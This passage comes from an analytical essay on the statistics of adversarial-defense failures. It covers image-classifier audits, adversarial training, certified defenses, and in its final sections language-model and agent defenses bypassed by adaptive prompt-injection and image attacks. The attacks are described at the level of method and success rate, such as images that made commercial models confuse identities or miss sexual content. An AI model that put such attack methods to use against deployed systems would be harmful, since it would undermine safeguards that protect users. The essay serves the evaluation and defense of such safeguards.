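In the fourth row, the failure rate is almost equal to the assumed $q$, because about 98% of the papers are unattacked. Anyone who states a figure for the whole literature is therefore mostly stating a belief about defenses that nobody has tested. Only the last row uses the attacks to estimate $q$, and it requires a random sample that doesn't exist.

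### What nine or thirteen defenses can tell

An exact 95% binomial interval shows how much a small random sample leaves open by including every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. In the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues, seven of nine defenses broke fully or partly, which gives an interval from about 40% to 97%. If the true rate were 40%, nine defenses drawn at random would include seven or more breakable ones only 2.5% of the time. If only the six full breaks count, the interval runs from about 30% to 93%.

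Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses in their 2020 audit, which gives an interval for the failure rate from about 75% to 100%. If the true rate were 75%, all thirteen would break with probability $0.75^{13}$, or 2.4%.

Neither interval applies to the whole literature. The calculation assumes that each defense was drawn independently and at random from the population in question, and it accounts only for chance variation in the draw. If the researchers' choice favored one sort of defense, the true rate can lie well outside the interval. Thirteen more hand-picked breaks would narrow the interval to between 87% and 100%, but wouldn't make it reliable for the papers that nobody had considered picking.

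The 2018 audit covered every defense that met its selection rule, so it has no sampling error within that group. The conference had twelve defense papers in all. Seven of those defenses are broken, and at most one more could be if the proofs for the two certified defenses are correct, so the failure rate among the twelve is between 58% and 67%. This range is narrow enough to be useful, and other researchers can check the proofs it depends on.

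The census shows that in 2018, acceptance at a leading conference, together with a claim to withstand a fully informed attacker, was poor evidence that a defense worked. One could also treat the nine papers as a sample of what the same conference would accept in other years. The interval from 40% to 97% would then be meaningful, but only if the next year's papers resembled those of 2018. They may have differed, because their developers could by then read the audit.

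### Rates by kind of defense

A single failure rate hides a large difference between kinds of defense. The four audits with fully informed attackers covered 41 defenses (unrelated to the 41 papers above). The only two whose claims held up used adversarial training. The other 39 were at least partly broken or fell short of their developers' reported results.

Two surviving defenses are too few to judge adversarial training. The 2020 re-test by Croce and Hein is more informative because it includes many variants. By a rough classification, 19 of its 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 rely mainly on some form of adversarial training.

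| Result of the re-test | Adversarial training (19 models) | Other methods (6 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost less than 6 points | 13 | 3 |
| Lost 11 to 40 points | 6 | 3 |
| Ended with less than 0.3% robust accuracy | 0 | 3 |

About a third of the adversarially trained models had badly inflated scores, so the common statement that adversarial training "holds up" needs qualifying. Still, none of them collapsed. The worst fell from a claimed robust accuracy of 66.9% to 26.93%, which is 40% of the original figure.

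Of the 19 models, ten had claimed scores of 55% or more. Six of those ten lost over 10 points in the re-test, while none of the nine with lower claims did. The six had claimed scores well above that of the original model from Mądry's group, but all scored below it when re-tested. Three of the four high-claim models that held up had used extra training data or pre-training, which plausibly explains their higher scores. The 55% line was chosen after seeing the results, so it might not separate another set of models as well. Still, a large claimed gain with no obvious source seems a good reason for suspicion.

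Of the six models in the other column, the three that collapsed restrict the network's internal features, regularize its gradients or change its training objective. The three that held up are Qin and colleagues' model and two by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who train a model so that its output curves less around each picture. Zimmermann and colleagues write that only adversarial training and its variants have held up over time. The curvature method may be an exception, since its two models lost less than three points each, but Croce and Hein attacked them only with an automatic package.

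Scores for adversarial training may still fall. *Auto-ART* cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a popular variant, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Even an accurate claim of robustness can have little practical value. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training.

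Certified defenses should have a failure rate near zero, although the software that checks their proofs can have mistakes. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within some distance of the submitted picture, not that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered the picture, the wrong label can be certified too. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence can certify everything while being nearly useless.

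This criticism doesn't refute the published claims, which count only test pictures that the model labels correctly and certifies before any attack. The guarantee holds for those pictures. The criticism matters more to someone running a website, who can't tell whether a stranger's picture has already been altered. Zhang and colleagues add that for randomized smoothing, which certifies a model by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input, the guaranteed distance is typically smaller than a change people could notice.

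The overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of defense is, because the kinds fail at such different rates. Suppose adversarial training fails at the rate in the table, 6 out of 19, and everything else fails 95% of the time. The overall rate is then 79% if a quarter of published defenses are adversarial training, 63% if half are, and 47% if three quarters are. Carlini, Rando and colleagues mention "dozens of variants" of adversarial training but don't say what share of the 1,652 papers they make up.

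### From past failures to a new defense

Most readers of a new paper don't need a rate for the whole literature. They want to know whether to believe this one defense. A common argument says they shouldn't:

1. Most audited defenses failed.
2. The audited defenses resemble the ones nobody has audited.
3. The new defense belongs to the same class.
4. Its developers' own tests add little.
5. So the new defense will probably fail too.

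The audits support the first premise well. The other three each need a separate defense.

The audits are a poor guide to the literature as a whole, because they merge or leave out dozens of ordinary variants of adversarial training. They are a much better guide to defenses that rely on something else. A less serious problem is that auditors can choose targets they expect to break, or designs odd enough to teach something, and some of this did happen in 2020. But choosing weak targets can't explain most of the failures. The auditors of 2017 and 2018 took whatever met a fixed rule and still broke ten out of ten and seven out of nine defenses, respectively, and Tramèr and colleagues dropped none of their initial choices.

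**Is the new defense in the same class?** Novelty is a weak reason to say no, though the defense's developers will often give it. They might argue that earlier failures of detectors are no evidence about a method nobody had thought of at the time. But the thirteen defenses of 2020 also had new and varied ideas, and well-known techniques were enough to break them all. Novelty may even have made those defenses harder for their own developers to test, since existing attacks suited older designs.

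The source of a defense's robustness is a better reason to put it in another class. The record suggests that a defense that uses plain adversarial training and makes a modest claim will lose a few points but otherwise hold up. Most models on RobustBench are of this type, and only one of the 54 from 2021 or later falls below half its clean accuracy.

Many new defenses belong to two classes because they add a component to an adversarially trained model. The combined score may well hold up because of the underlying model, even if the new component contributes nothing, so it helps to check the two separately. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained model no extra robustness. The same was true of five of the nine defenses in the 2022 audit.

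The objection is quite strong when it comes to developers' tests, because good tests clearly matter. Both defenses that survived the 2018 audit had developers who ran strong attacks. A reader who ignored all developers' tests would have missed the best clue to which defenses in that group would survive.

A short calculation shows how good a test has to be. Suppose that 80% of defenses in the new one's class are breakable, close to the rate in the 2018 audit. Let $m$ be the chance that a breakable defense survives the test anyway, and assume that a sound defense always survives it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a defense is breakable after it has survived is

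$$P(\text{breakable} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{0.8\,m}{0.8\,m + 0.2}.$$

| Share of breakable defenses that the test catches | Chance that a survivor is still breakable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 94% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

If 80% of defenses are breakable, a test has to catch three out of four of those before a defense that passes is as likely to be sound as breakable. For a passing defense to be 80% likely to be sound, the test has to catch about 94% of the breakable ones.

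The 80% comes from published defenses, and nearly all of those had already passed their developers' tests, because a defense that fails its own evaluation rarely becomes a paper. The 80% therefore already accounts for an ordinary pass, which shouldn't be counted again. The test in the calculation has to be an additional one, and $m$ is the chance that a breakable defense that survived the usual attacks also survives this test. Another attack of the usual type will probably fail for the same reason the others did, so the applicable estimate is near the second row of the table.

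The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues could serve as the extra check, because it tests the attack itself. Two of thirteen weak evaluations passed it, so $m$ is about 15%, and a pass would lower the chance that a defense is breakable from 80% to 38%. With only thirteen cases, the 95% interval for $m$ runs from 2% to 45%, which puts the chance after a pass anywhere between 7% and 65%. The estimate also assumes that a weak evaluation is equivalent to a breakable defense, and it would be too low if developers began adjusting their attacks just to pass. Even so, a pass would be stronger evidence than surviving several more attacks of the familiar kind.

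Zimmermann and colleagues go further and say that "not robust" should be the null hypothesis for every new defense, which leaves its proposers to supply evidence that it works. This rule would be sensible even if half of all defenses worked, because a false sense of security is dangerous, so it shouldn't be quoted as an estimate that nearly all of them fail.

With these corrections, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the usual one. A new defense is more likely than not to break if it has no proof, doesn't rely on adversarial training and comes with only the usual tests. The record gives no good reason to expect a new variant of adversarial training to collapse, but it does justify doubt about any large improvement its paper reports.

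### Do the rates carry over to language models?

Defenses for language models share some of the weaknesses of the earlier image defenses. Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed all twelve defenses in their 2025 audit, judge that evaluation is now worse than it was for image defenses a decade earlier. Many developers test against a fixed list of old attack prompts, which can't adapt to the defense. One defense repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Fixed prompts hardly ever got past this defense, but a search that adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

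That is a good reason to distrust the developers' figures, but the failure rates for image defenses don't carry over. The clearest sign is that adversarial training, the most reliable kind of image defense, has no reliable counterpart yet. Three of the twelve defenses trained the model on attacks in much the same way, and they broke along with the rest.

A likely explanation is that adversarial training is only as good as the attack that supplies its examples. For images, a fast gradient attack finds most of the weaknesses. For language models, according to Nasr and colleagues, automated attacks are slow, expensive and hard to tune, and skilled people still do better by trial and error. A weak training attack probably hurt ME-Net, one of the image defenses, in the same way.

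The lack of strong automated attacks also makes a failed attack harder to interpret. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as agents, includes attacks its developers designed by hand for its scenarios. The table compares the success rates of these attacks with those of a standard attack template disguised as important instructions.

| Model | Standard template | Adaptive attack |
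|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

*AgentDyn* concludes that attacks currently lag behind defenses. This is the best evidence against assuming that everything will break, and the newest models may be harder to attack. But in the image record, many attack success rates were low only until someone wrote a better attack. The table can't show whether the newest models are more robust or the attacks are still too weak. It also describes the robustness of whole models, whereas the audits mostly tested published methods for protecting a model.

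The same difficulty applies to *APEX* (2026), which presents a new defense for agents. The paper reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks. On a third, it tried another attack but left it out of the stress tests because it did little better than the original attacks. The paper acknowledges that a broader evaluation would need attacks that challenge the defense more. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues bypassed had also started with attack success rates near zero, so the zero alone is weak evidence that the defense is robust.

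Some false claims about language-model defenses wouldn't show up in a count of breaks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a filter that is supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests. With the attack, prompts, defense and judge unchanged, the guardrail gave a significant benefit in three of four test settings or in none, depending on which text the evaluators put in one of its internal slots. A stronger attack would not reveal this kind of error, so auditors who only attack defenses could miss it and report a failure rate that is too low.

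The image record applies most directly to language models that also accept pictures. Zhang and colleagues used a standard gradient attack on publicly available image models to alter pictures, then submitted the pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose internals they couldn't see. Attacks meant to make a model mistake one person for another or overlook sexual content succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. The attacks didn't test any specific claim of robustness, so they don't count as breaks of published defenses. But a defense proposed for the picture input of such a model faces the same kind of attack as the defenses in the image audits, so the failure rates in those audits are a reasonable starting point for judging it.
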